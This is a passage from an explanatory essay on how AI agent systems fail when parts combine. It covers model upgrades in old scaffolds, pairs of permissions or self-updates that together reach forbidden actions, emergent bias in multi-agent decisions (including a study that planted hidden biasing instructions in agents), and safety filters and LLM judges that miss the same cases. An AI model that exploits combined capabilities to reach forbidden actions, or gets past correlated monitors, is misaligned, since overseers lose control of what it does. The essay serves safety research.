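An error is eventually repaired with probability r / (r + b), so with r at 25% and b at 5%, five in six errors are repaired. Adding repair can therefore increase the share of clean runs more than improving accuracy does. Without any repair, halving the error rate q from 3% to 1.5% would raise that share from 5% to 22%. Keeping q at 3% and repairing 10% of errors per step would raise it to 36%. A test that gives a step clean inputs and counts its mistakes measures only q, so two agents with the same score on it can have very different success rates on a long task.

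Wang and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration. Real rates of error and repair probably change during a run, and some evidence suggests that one error makes the next more likely. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues gave a model the knowledge and plan it needed but planted wrong answers in the record of its earlier work, and its later accuracy fell. They also cite figures for an early coding agent built on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. These figures are weaker evidence, because edits fail more often on hard tasks regardless of earlier errors.

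The error rate can rise within individual runs after a mistake while falling across many tasks, because the tasks still on track are increasingly the easy ones.

To trace real errors, Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In one collection of 88 runs, the original error typically came 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence in the record, such as a web page showing a different figure, contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, an agent changed its next action but kept the false premise that had caused the problem.

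Wang and colleagues studied only runs that failed, so these figures don't show that agents never repair their errors. A run in which an agent fixed its mistake would usually have succeeded and been left out of the sample. Estimating r therefore requires successful runs as well.

The annotations show more clearly which remedies would have helped in the failed runs. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated the error.

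### A corrected word list and a worse caption

Correcting one stage can make the final result worse, unlike in the cases above, where fewer errors at a stage should improve it. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) gives a well-known demonstration, using a photo-captioning system built years before today's language models. A detector first listed words for what was in the picture. A language model, which could not see the picture, turned the words into 500 possible captions. A ranker then picked the caption that fitted the picture best.

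One photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses at a keyboard. The detector wrongly listed a computer, and the system wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer." When people corrected the word list, the new caption described "a person wearing glasses" holding the bear on a keyboard, although there was no person in the picture. The language model apparently assigned such a low probability to a bear wearing glasses that it added a person to the caption.

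Nushi and colleagues measured such effects on 1,000 images by replacing one stage's output with the known correct one, a method called oracle substitution. Paid workers supplied the corrections, and others judged the resulting captions.

| Output that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector: activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector: objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector: objects and activities | 68.0% |
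| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three stages | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities reduced the number of satisfactory captions by seven in 1,000 images. That difference could be chance, but the captions' average language score also fell, from 4.51 to 4.43 out of 5. Even with the right verbs, the language model produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office." Most corrections helped, however, and the largest gain came from correcting the ranker, although the designers had expected it to come from the detector.

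*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) traces the problem to a lack of specifications. A program that calculates income tax has a correct output for every input, so fixing a bug in one part shouldn't make the whole less correct, though it may expose a bug elsewhere. Nobody can specify the correct caption for every photograph, so developers train or adjust each part of a captioning system until the results look good. A later part may learn to compensate for common mistakes in its input, and when an improved earlier part stops making those mistakes, the compensation causes new errors.

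Suppose the refund agent's base model always leaves sales tax out of refunds, so the shop's engineers make the scaffold add 10%. For an $80 lamp, the model proposes $80 and the customer correctly receives $88. The shop then rents a better model, which includes the tax and proposes $88. The scaffold still adds 10%, so the customer receives $96.80. The filter lets the payment through because it is below $100. The new model would have scored higher than the old one in a test of the model alone.

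### Where the extra error comes from

In the refund example, the shop can solve the problem by updating the scaffold. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) asked in *Fixes That Fail* whether a better part can harm the system even after the developer retrains everything that depends on it. They call a change a self-defeating improvement when the new model beats the old one on its own test but at least one later model gets worse despite retraining.

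To explain how this can happen, they compare a later model with the best one that could possibly exist and divide its additional error into three parts:

additional error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error.

Upstream error is the part of a pipeline's error that would remain even if the later model were perfect, because the earlier model's output lacks information the later model needs. For example, an image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike. A later model that identifies breeds would then have less information to distinguish them.

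Approximation error arises when the later model is too simple to use the information it receives. In one of Wu and colleagues' illustrations, the later model can separate two classes of points only with a straight line. The improved earlier model places the points closer to their true positions, but the boundary between the classes is now curved.

Estimation error arises when the later model could use the better information but has too few training examples to learn how. A new input can require a more complicated rule than the old one did, and the developer may have only enough data for the model to learn the simpler one.

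When the later model receives the outputs of two earlier models, Wu and colleagues count part of the upstream error separately and call it compatibility error. It grows when the two earlier models stop complementing each other. Suppose the shop's two fraud filters each miss 10% of frauds but never the same ones, so no fraud gets past both. The shop then replaces the first filter with one that misses only 5%. If the second filter misses those same frauds, 5% of all frauds now get through, even though the new filter misses half as many as the old one did.

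### Better distance estimates and worse detection

Wu and colleagues then produced self-defeating improvements in the kind of system a self-driving car might use. Two cameras photograph a street from slightly different positions. The first model estimates the disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the two images, and a simple formula turns this into a distance. Other models use the distances to detect cars and pedestrians.

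Distance is inversely proportional to disparity, so the same disparity error causes a much larger distance error for faraway objects. If an object 10 meters away has a disparity of 40 pixels, one at 50 meters has a disparity of 8. Underestimating each disparity by one pixel places the near object about a quarter of a meter too far away and the distant one about 7 meters too far.

The old model was trained to minimize errors in distance, and the new one to minimize errors in disparity. The new model did better on the standard test, which measures disparity, with an average error of 1.21 compared with 1.28. Wu and colleagues then retrained two types of detector on each model's output and measured average precision, a detection score where higher is better.

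| Average precision in three dimensions | Old disparity model | New disparity model | Perfect disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN detector | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet detector | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN detector | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet detector | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

Car detection got slightly worse with both detectors, probably because of upstream error. The new model was more accurate within 20 meters but less accurate beyond that, and most of the cars were far away.

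That doesn't explain the pedestrian results, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 meters, where the new model was more accurate. But the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier, and this seems to have made it harder for them to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, the new model gave better results with both Point-RCNN (34.2 compared with 30.5) and Frustum PointNet (46.1 compared with 44.1).

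Even so, Point-RCNN with the new model only matched its best result with the old one, 34.4. Perfect disparities would have raised every score by 19 to 28 points. Improving the earlier model can therefore be very valuable, but a small gain in its average score doesn't show whether it improved on the cases that the later models need.

### New models in old scaffolds

The closest parallel in today's agents is replacing the base model. Software engineers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described systems that got better or worse after an AI company updated its model, even though the engineers had changed nothing. One recalled that workarounds built for a weaker model had become "shackles" on a stronger one.

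There is some benchmark evidence that a better model can make an agent worse. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that, on the benchmark AstaBench, putting a leading model into existing agents modestly improved a general-purpose agent but lowered the scores of several specialized agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the same upgrade from GLM-5.3 Flash improved one coding agent more than twice as much as either of two others. All three agents improved, so this result is evidence that an upgrade's value depends on the scaffold, but not that an upgrade can do harm.

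An upgrade usually helps, often by a lot. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that one coding scaffold solved 49.0% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. Another solved 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. These gains are far larger than the losses of a point or so in car detection. Newer models also did significantly better in *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), a study of agents that reuse neuroscience data.

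The reported declines are also weaker evidence than Wu and colleagues' experiment, which retrained the later models before comparing results. In AstaBench, the new model was placed in agents that developers had adjusted for an older one. Some of the decline may come from small details such as the format of a tool call. *MuninAI* reports that adding another model from the same family required no changes to the scaffold, but adding one from a different family did. It recommends inspecting every part that interprets the model's output before trusting the first score.

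A developer can separate these causes by testing the new model in the old scaffold and then in a modified one. If the refund shop's new model overpays customers in the first test but pays them correctly once the engineers remove the scaffold's 10% tax adjustment, the fault was in the scaffold, and the shop has no reason to go back to the old model.

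## Acceptable parts whose combination is unsafe or biased

The new model included sales tax, while the old scaffold kept adding 10%. Each part was sensible on its own, but they no longer worked together, which cost the shop a few dollars per refund. Even without a new model, interaction failures can also give a system a power nobody intended or make its decisions less fair.

### Two permissions and one forbidden result

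Suppose the shop adds two more agents. One can update customers' profiles, including the bank account on file, but can't send money. The other can send refunds, but only to the account on file. A tester who examines either agent alone will find that it can't pay a stranger. Together, the agents can put a stranger's account on file and send a refund to it.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) states as a theorem that two safe sets of capabilities can combine into an unsafe one. The paper describes a system by its capabilities and by rules that specify which capabilities together produce another. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), contains everything that a system starting with A can eventually do. To find it, one applies every rule whose conditions are all in the set, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains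 nothing forbidden.

The proof is a single example. Let a and b be harmless, let f be forbidden, and let the only rule be that a and b together produce f. Then

cl({a}) = {a}, cl({b}) = {b}, cl({a, b}) = {a, b, f}.

An agent with only capability a is safe, and so is an agent with only capability b, but the two together reach the forbidden result f. No smaller example exists, because this kind of failure requires two different starting capabilities and a forbidden result that differs from both.

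Designers often draw such systems as arrows between pairs of capabilities, where an arrow from a to f means that a alone is enough to get f. These diagrams can't represent the shop's problem, because every path to f starts from one capability. If two agents can reach f together, one of them could already reach it alone. The diagram doesn't show the danger if the designer leaves out the arrows to f, and it wrongly marks each agent as unsafe by itself if the designer includes them. Spera acknowledges that a designer can add an artificial node for "a and b together", but the designer must already know that the combination matters.

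The theorem shows only that such pairs can exist. Spera says that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied for decades how people gain access by combining permissions. The paper's one relevant measurement is that in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs of agents that use tools, some step needed two or more earlier results at once. This doesn't measure how many runs were unsafe, because such a dependency can be harmless. In Spera's travel example, the agent can issue an itinerary only after it has booked both a flight and a hotel.

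Two assumptions also limit how well the theorem applies to agents. First, it takes the list of rules as given. With a complete list, a program could quickly compute the closure of the combined agents, and the developer would find the danger before deployment. Nobody has such a list for a language model, which may reach f by a route that no designer wrote down. Second, the framework implies that removing a capability never makes a safe system unsafe. That is reasonable for permissions but not for filters, since removing the shop's fraud filter would create a danger.

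### Ordinary updates to memory, prompts and tools

Experiments are needed to measure how often acceptable parts combine into an unsafe or biased whole. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on agents that revise themselves. Such an agent may save lessons from past tasks in its memory, rewrite its prompts, or build new tools, while its base model stays the same. Existing safeguards typically check each update, or each new version of the agent, before accepting it.

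Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a rule that lets an authorized group access the bank accounts on a list. An update to the prompt adds Bob to the group, and an update to the memory adds a new account to the list. If only the prompt is updated, nobody can access the new account, and if only the memory is updated, Bob isn't authorized. When both are updated, Bob can access the new account.

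Zhang and colleagues used four published methods to generate updates to an agent's memory, prompts, saved procedures and tools. They put all the updates into one scaffold with Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025. The tasks came from three safety benchmarks with the attacks removed, so nobody was trying to make the agent misbehave.

For each user request and each pair of updates to different parts, they ran four configurations:

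| Configuration | First update | Second update | Condition for counting the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Off | Off | Safe |
| 10 | On | Off | Safe, and the agent still does the task |
| 01 | Off | On | Safe, and the agent still does the task |
| 11 | On | On | None, because this is the combination under test |

A case is eligible only if the first three configurations meet their conditions. This excludes failures that a test of one update would have caught, and updates that are safe only because they stop the agent from doing its job. An eligible case counts as a failure if configuration 11 violates the benchmark's safety criterion and the record of the run shows that the violation depended on both updates. The record is necessary because an agent can act differently on two runs of the same configuration, so a violation that appears only in the last run could be due to chance.

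| Benchmark | Cases tested | Eligible cases | Unsafe only when joined | Share of eligible cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% | 3.7% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% | 1.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Zhang and colleagues then tested three updates at a time, which takes eight configurations per case. A case was eligible only if the original agent, all three single updates and all three pairs passed. In 15 of 138 eligible cases on AgentDojo and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench, the agent was unsafe only with all three updates. Agent-SafetyBench had only nine eligible cases, too few to analyze. Testing every update alone and in pairs would have missed all 18 failures.

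### Why the rates differ so much

The 600 AgentDojo cases vary little because they all use versions of one banking request, in which a customer asks the agent to calculate a refund. Zhang and colleagues paired one new tool with each of ten other updates, one to memory and nine to prompts, and tested each pair on 60 versions of the request. A dangerous pair may fail on many versions, so the 22 failures could come from only a few distinct problems. The three-way cases vary even less because they all use the same memory update and tool.

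The Agent-SafetyBench rate is based on 11 cases. Even if the cases were independent, two failures would be consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 52%.

Agent Security Bench is much broader, with 47 tasks for ten agents in different fields, such as finance, law and medicine. Each update came from one task, and Zhang and colleagues tested it on other tasks for the same agent, where it was often less relevant to the request. They had also screened these updates more strictly, rejecting 61 of 235 packages of updates, for example because the agent used the new tool when only one of the updates was active. They also dropped four tasks whose wording might have authorized the tool.

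The eligibility rule accounts for much of the difference in failure rates between benchmarks. It removed 74% of the cases on AgentDojo and 94% on Agent-SafetyBench, but only 9% on Agent Security Bench. As a share of all cases tested, failures range from 1.1% to 3.7%, so an 18% rate among eligible cases on one benchmark and a 1.5% rate on another don't mean that combining updates is twelve times as dangerous on the first. The rate among eligible cases is still the relevant one for a developer who already rejects updates that fail alone, since only those cases would get through.

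Zhang and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate how common these failures are in deployed agents. They used one model, which is well behind today's best, and their own mix of updating methods. A stronger model might notice that a combination of updates gives it access it shouldn't have, or might be quicker to use that access. The experiment still shows that ordinary updates can interact dangerously without an attacker, and that some of these interactions need three parts.

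### Thirty parts and 1,300 combinations

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Zhang and colleagues count the ways to combine parts of at least two types, with no more than one part of each type. For d types with n versions of each, the number is

C(d, 2) × n² + C(d, 3) × n³ + … + C(d, d) × nᵈ,

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k types out of d. Memory, prompts and tools are three types. If each has ten versions, there are 3 × 10² = 300 pairs and 10³ = 1,000 triples, or 1,300 combinations in all.

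| Types | Versions of each | Pairs | Triples | Sets of four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 300 | 1,000 | – | 1,300 |
| 3 | 20 | 1,200 | 8,000 | – | 9,200 |
| 4 | 10 | 600 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 14,600 |

An eleventh prompt would add 120 combinations to the original 1,300: ten with a memory, ten with a tool and 100 with both. The developer would also have to test each combination on many requests. Testing the original 1,300 combinations on 50 requests each would take 65,000 runs, not counting repeats.

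Even this count is too low if an agent can use several memories or tools at once, as most can. Thirty parts can form more than a billion combinations of two or more. Parts of the same type can also be dangerous together. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Yan and colleagues in which lessons that were harmless one at a time made an agent less safe when its memory held several of them.

Most combinations are presumably harmless because most parts are unrelated, but it is hard to know which ones to test. Testing the whole agent after every update doesn't fully solve this, because even when two updates are both present, the tests may not include a request that uses both. When Zhang and colleagues applied an existing method that re-evaluates the entire scaffold after each update, six of the AgentDojo cases still failed, compared with 22 without it.

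### Three models that discuss a decision

Combining models can also change how fairly a system treats people. Some developers have several models discuss a question, hoping they will correct one another's mistakes. Hiring research has already proved that a process made of fair stages can be unfair, and the same can happen when models vote.

Suppose three models judge the same 100 men and 100 women, and each is wrong about ten men and ten women, so each has equal error rates for men and women. If all three are wrong about the same ten men, a majority vote is also wrong about those ten. If each is wrong about a different ten women, at least two models are right about every woman, so the vote is too. The combined system then has a gap of ten percentage points that none of its members had. As with two filters, the result depends on which cases the models get wrong together.

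*Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such effects occur in practice. Most of the researchers work at Visa, which has an interest in whether banks can use these systems. They used ten models to build 12 three-model systems that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and eight that predict whether a borrower is a high credit risk. The tests used records of 488 and 763 people from two standard datasets.

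The models discussed each person in one of two ways. In the shared discussion, each model received the other models' answers and reasons as the discussion went on. In the draft method, each model first answered independently and then revised its answer after receiving the other drafts. Both continued until all three agreed, or for up to five rounds. The main measure of bias was the difference between accuracy for men and accuracy for women. For three of the income systems, the differences in percentage points were:

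| Members | Each member alone | Shared discussion | Draft method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

The first system is more biased than any of its members, and the second is less biased than any of its own. These differences are small for a test of 488 people. About a third of the people in the full income dataset are women, so if the sample is similar, changing three decisions about women would move the gap by almost two points.

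The first system looks very different when measured by the share of people earning more than $50,000 that it recognizes. When its three models worked alone, this share differed between men and women by 13.1, 6.9 and 15.1 percentage points. After the shared discussion, the difference was only 0.3 points. So the system with the worst accuracy gap comes very close to equal opportunity, which requires equal treatment of people who qualify. An auditor would have to decide which measure matters before calling the system more biased than its members.

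Across all the systems, discussion usually reduced bias slightly. Madigan and colleagues compared each system with each of its members and calculated the change as a proportion of the member's own bias. The median change in the accuracy gap was −3% in the income task and −8% in the credit task. But in 5% of the comparisons, the gap increased by more than 38% in the income task and more than 45% in the credit task. For some measures, the largest increases were about tenfold.

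Calculating the change relative to a member's bias exaggerates this upper tail, because dividing by a bias close to zero gives a huge number. For example, Grok 4's precision (the share of people predicted to earn more than $50,000 who do) differed by only 2.3 points between men and women. The three-model system that included it had a gap of 25.6 points after the shared discussion, a tenfold increase. But Claude Sonnet 4, another member, had a gap of 27.7 points by itself, so the discussion slightly reduced the bias relative to that member. The most extreme percentiles also depend on only one or two comparisons, because there were at most 72 for either task.

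Madigan and colleagues conclude that developers must test the whole system for bias. Their data support this conclusion because the individual agents' scores don't predict the system's score. However, the data don't show that discussion among agents usually makes decisions less fair.

### How chance can look like bias

Random variation between runs makes small disparities hard to measure. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found a mistake in an earlier draft of their work that made this problem worse. They gave models identical job, loan and medical profiles under names that suggested six combinations of race and sex, then compared the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups with the difference between two runs of the same profile. The gap between groups was about 2.4 times the difference between runs, and they took this as evidence of substantial disparity.

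The result was almost entirely a statistical artifact. The highest and lowest of six random scores differ more on average than two scores from the same distribution do, by a factor of about 2.25 if the scores are normally distributed. A fair test would compare the six-group gap with the gap between the highest and lowest of six runs of one profile.

Morla and colleagues had also predicted that disparity would grow as the procedure became more elaborate, from a direct answer to reasoning, a panel discussion and a request for more information. They didn't find this pattern in the four models they tested. But every procedure, including the panel, was a single call in which one model played all the parts, so the result provides little evidence about separate models that exchange messages.

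### One biased agent and three biased agents

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a bias to follow it through a pipeline of agents that predicted which students would fail a course. In some runs, an agent had hidden instructions to favor either women or men in borderline cases.

The full pipeline had three language-model agents and one conventional statistical model. The first agent, an explainer, summarized patterns in the data, and the second, a predictor, used the summary to estimate each student's chance of failing. If the predictor and the statistical model agreed on whether a student would fail, the system used the statistical model's estimate. If they disagreed, the third agent, a judge, decided.

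The paper measures how far the secret instruction moves the predictions:

shift = (fall in the favored group's predicted failure rate) + (rise in the other group's).

For instance, if the instruction lowers the predicted failure rate for women from 30% to 20% and raises it for men from 30% to 35%, the shift is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. For a mathematics course and an instruction to favor women, the shifts were:

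| Model | Explainer biased | Predictor biased | Judge biased | Sum of the three | All three biased at once | Biased predictor with no pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.070 | 0.103 | 0.088 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.076 | 0.184 | 0.090 | 0.171 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.103 | 0.077 | 0.008 | 0.188 | 0.366 | 0.387 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.040 | 0.065 | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.083 | 0.290 |
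| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.087 | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.194 | 0.143 | 0.296 |

With Gemini 3, biasing all three agents at once had almost twice the effect of biasing each one separately and adding the results. An auditor who biased one agent at a time would have found no shift above about 0.10 and could have badly underestimated the danger.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to how the pipeline settles disagreements. A biased predictor has little influence as long as the statistical model agrees with it or a fair judge corrects it, and a biased judge has little influence if few cases reach it. As with Spera's a and b, the large effect requires both biases, because the predictor then disagrees with the statistical model more often and the judge settles those extra disagreements in favor of the same group.

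The paper's abstract presents this amplification as a general result, but in this test the joint effect exceeded the sum for only two of the five models and fell below it for the other three. For one of the two, GPT-5.4, the excess was smaller than the measurement uncertainty. For four of the five models, biasing every agent also produced a smaller shift than biasing the predictor alone, though only slightly smaller for Gemini 3, so the pipeline mostly suppressed the planted bias. The test set was also small, with about 79 students, and on a second course Gemini 3's joint effect was only 0.140, compared with a sum of 0.113.

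### Chains, networks and changed decisions

*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) varies how agents communicate. Four agents in a row assigned probabilities to three people who differed in age, sex and race, such as candidates for an organ transplant. Each agent received the reasoning of the agents before it. Across 70 scenarios and eight models, the probabilities generally became more uneven along the chain, and giving the agents different roles or personas didn't prevent this.

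Li and colleagues call this unevenness bias, but their measure rises whenever the agents become more decisive, whichever person they favor. A system that strongly favored a man in half the scenarios and a woman in the other half would score high without disadvantaging either sex overall. Li and colleagues also report that the systems tended to prefer younger people, women and Black people, which is more direct evidence of unequal treatment. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are several generations old.

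In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of the network more carefully. They run a group of agents once normally and once with one or more agents' answers replaced by fixed, biased ones, then count how many later decisions change. This reverses oracle substitution by inserting a biased answer instead of a correct one. The agents, built on Qwen and Gemma models, predict people's incomes, whether defendants will reoffend, and whether patients will return to the hospital.

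Agents in a chain or a ring changed their decisions most, and agents that heard from many others changed less. This may be because an agent in a chain has fewer unbiased answers to weigh against the biased one. In a star-shaped network, where all messages pass through a central agent, replacing the central agent's answer had a larger effect than replacing an outer agent's. Some models adopted the inserted bias, some moved away from it, and some changed their decisions in no consistent direction.

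Chataigner and colleagues also found that overall fairness scores can hide many of these changes. If a biased message causes a system to reject 20 men it would have approved and approve 20 others it would have rejected, the approval rate for men stays the same even though 40 men get a different decision.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) goes further and argues that the safety of these systems depends mainly on how their agents are arranged. It reports that changing the order of the agents can change the outcome dramatically, and that some systems meet a fairness measure only by abandoning their task. The experiment on student grades is evidence against so strong a claim, because the choice of model also mattered a great deal. With the same pipeline and instructions, the shift was 0.083 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.366 for Gemini 3.

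### The same number of applicants but different people

A change of procedure can decide who gets an opportunity even when nobody deliberately introduces bias. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each screened applications for 200 job postings in two ways. Each posting had a strong, a borderline and a weak résumé written for the test.

In the one-call screen, the model read the résumé and the posting together and scored the match from both the employer's and the candidate's perspectives. The application passed if the average score was at least 0.75. In the two-agent screen, one agent had only the résumé and the other had only the posting. They exchanged questions and evidence, typically over eight calls, and fixed rules turned their changing scores into a decision. The two-agent screen also rejected a résumé immediately if it listed fewer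 than 10% of the required skills.

With Opus 4.7, the one-call screen passed 204 of the 600 applications and the two-agent screen passed 213. The two-agent screen rejected 15 applications that the one-call screen had passed, and it passed 24 that the one-call screen had rejected, so 39 decisions changed even though the total rose by only nine. With GPT-5.5, the number passed rose from 200 to 236, and 48 decisions changed.

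Lowering the cutoff for the one-call screen doesn't reproduce the two-agent results. Gao and Jiang ran both screens three times on the borderline applications and chose a cutoff at which they passed about the same number. With GPT-5.5, 43 applications passed the one-call screen all three times and 36 passed the two-agent screen all three times, but only 24 did both. With Opus 4.7, the numbers were 28, 20 and 12.

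Some of these differences may not last. Across both models, 34 of the 36 selections shared by both procedures passed all three new runs of the two-agent screen, compared with 11 of the 20 selections specific to that screen. An applicant who gets through because of the two-agent procedure may therefore be rejected if the employer runs it again.

Gao and Jiang don't say which screen is better, because the applicants weren't real and nobody can check how well they would have done the job. The screens also differ in their scoring rules and number of model calls, among other things, so the experiment doesn't show that the conversation alone caused the changes. It doesn't measure bias either, because Gao and Jiang didn't compare demographic groups. But an employer that had calculated adverse impact ratios for the one-call screen would have to recalculate them for the two-agent screen, even if it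 used the same model and a similar number of people passed.

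## Filters and judges that miss the same cases

Developers usually guard against an agent's dangerous actions with a filter, and add a second filter to catch the first one's mistakes. Dung and Mai (2025) give the arithmetic behind this practice, known as defense in depth, in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they fail in exactly the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

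Real filters fall somewhere in between, and as the bounds on joint failure show, their separate error rates can't settle where.

### How hard cases defeat a second filter

Suppose the refund shop tests two fraud filters on 1,000 fraudulent payments, 900 easy to recognize and 100 hard. Each filter catches 882 of the easy ones (98%) and 18 of the hard ones (18%), or 90% overall.

| | Easy frauds | Hard frauds | All frauds |
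|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the first filter | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Get past the first filter | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Get past both filters | 0.4 | 67.2 | 67.6 |

Within each group the filters' misses are independent, so the second filter misses 2% of the easy frauds that reach it and 82% of the hard ones. Together the filters miss 6.8% of all frauds, not the 1% that comes from multiplying 10% by 10%. The second filter catches 90% of frauds when the shop tests it alone, but only about a third of the frauds that get past the first filter, because most of those are hard.

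Adding more filters of the same kind helps slowly:

| Number of filters | Frauds missed if all misses were independent | Frauds missed in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.4% |

A short formula gives the size of the gap for two filters. Let q be the chance that a filter misses a particular case. If q is the same for both filters, then

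joint rate = average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q.

In the example, the joint rate is 0.01 + 0.0576 = 0.0676. The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty raises the joint rate above the product.

Different cases may also be hard for different filters. The variance in the formula then becomes the covariance between two filters' chances of missing a case, which can be negative. Suppose the 100 frauds that are hard for the first filter are easy for the second, and another 100 are hard only for the second. Each filter still catches 90%, but together they miss only about 0.4%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. Developers who combine different kinds of filter hope for a result like this.

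### Separately written programs and common causes

Software engineers had the same hope for N-version programming, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates to 1978. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that the majority of the programs produce. The method assumes that different teams make different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) used 27 separately written versions of one program to test whether such versions fail independently. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, reports that each version went through a million automated tests and that many failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson concluded that the versions' errors were not independent, but limited this conclusion to the problem they had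 chosen. Their result matters again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, as Shape of Code notes.

In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure is the failure of several components from one shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on these failures. They can cancel the benefit of backup equipment. For example, if one flood can stop both of a plant's emergency pumps, the second pump doesn't protect the plant against floods.

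An agent's filters can all miss the same case because they share a faulty input. If the scaffold's summary of a conversation omits an earlier refund, every filter that reads the summary may approve a second refund. Testing the filters together on complete conversations would not reveal this problem, because the omission is in the summary.

The standard calculation uses a beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the components at once. If each of N components fails with probability q, then

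P(all fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)^N.

With q and β both at 10%, two components fail together about 1.8% of the time and ten about 1.0%. Each added component shrinks the second term, but the first stays at 1%, so adding components can't bring the rate below 1%.

Very small joint miss rates are also hard to measure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when a system must almost never fail. If a test of n cases finds no joint miss, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. To show that two filters together miss fewer than one fraud in 10,000, the shop would need to test them on about 30,000 frauds without a joint miss.

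### One rule layer and four judges

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Chenglin Yang measured how often filters that check an agent's next action, such as deleting a database, miss the same cases. The test used 1,119 written actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One filter was a rule layer, a set of 174 text patterns from Yang's earlier system. The other four were judges built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Every filter could allow an action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a human.

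| Pair of filters | Miss rate of each alone | Joint rate if independent | Actual joint rate | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |
| Rule layer and Sonnet | 13.4%, 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.13 |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10.5%, 17.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% | 1.21 |

These figures count a referral to a human as a catch. Of the 59 bad actions that Opus missed, the rule layer caught 52, or 88%, about the same share as it caught overall. Haiku caught only 30 of the 59, or 51%, although it caught 89% of all bad actions. In the beta-factor formula, a β slightly under one half would produce that much overlap between the two models' misses.

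The last column answers a hypothetical question: how many independent filters, each with the pair's typical miss rate, would produce the joint rate that Yang found? The formula is

equivalent layers = ln(joint rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the miss rates (for two filters, the square root of their product). For Haiku and Opus, this is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. The two filters in the easy-and-hard example come to 1.17.

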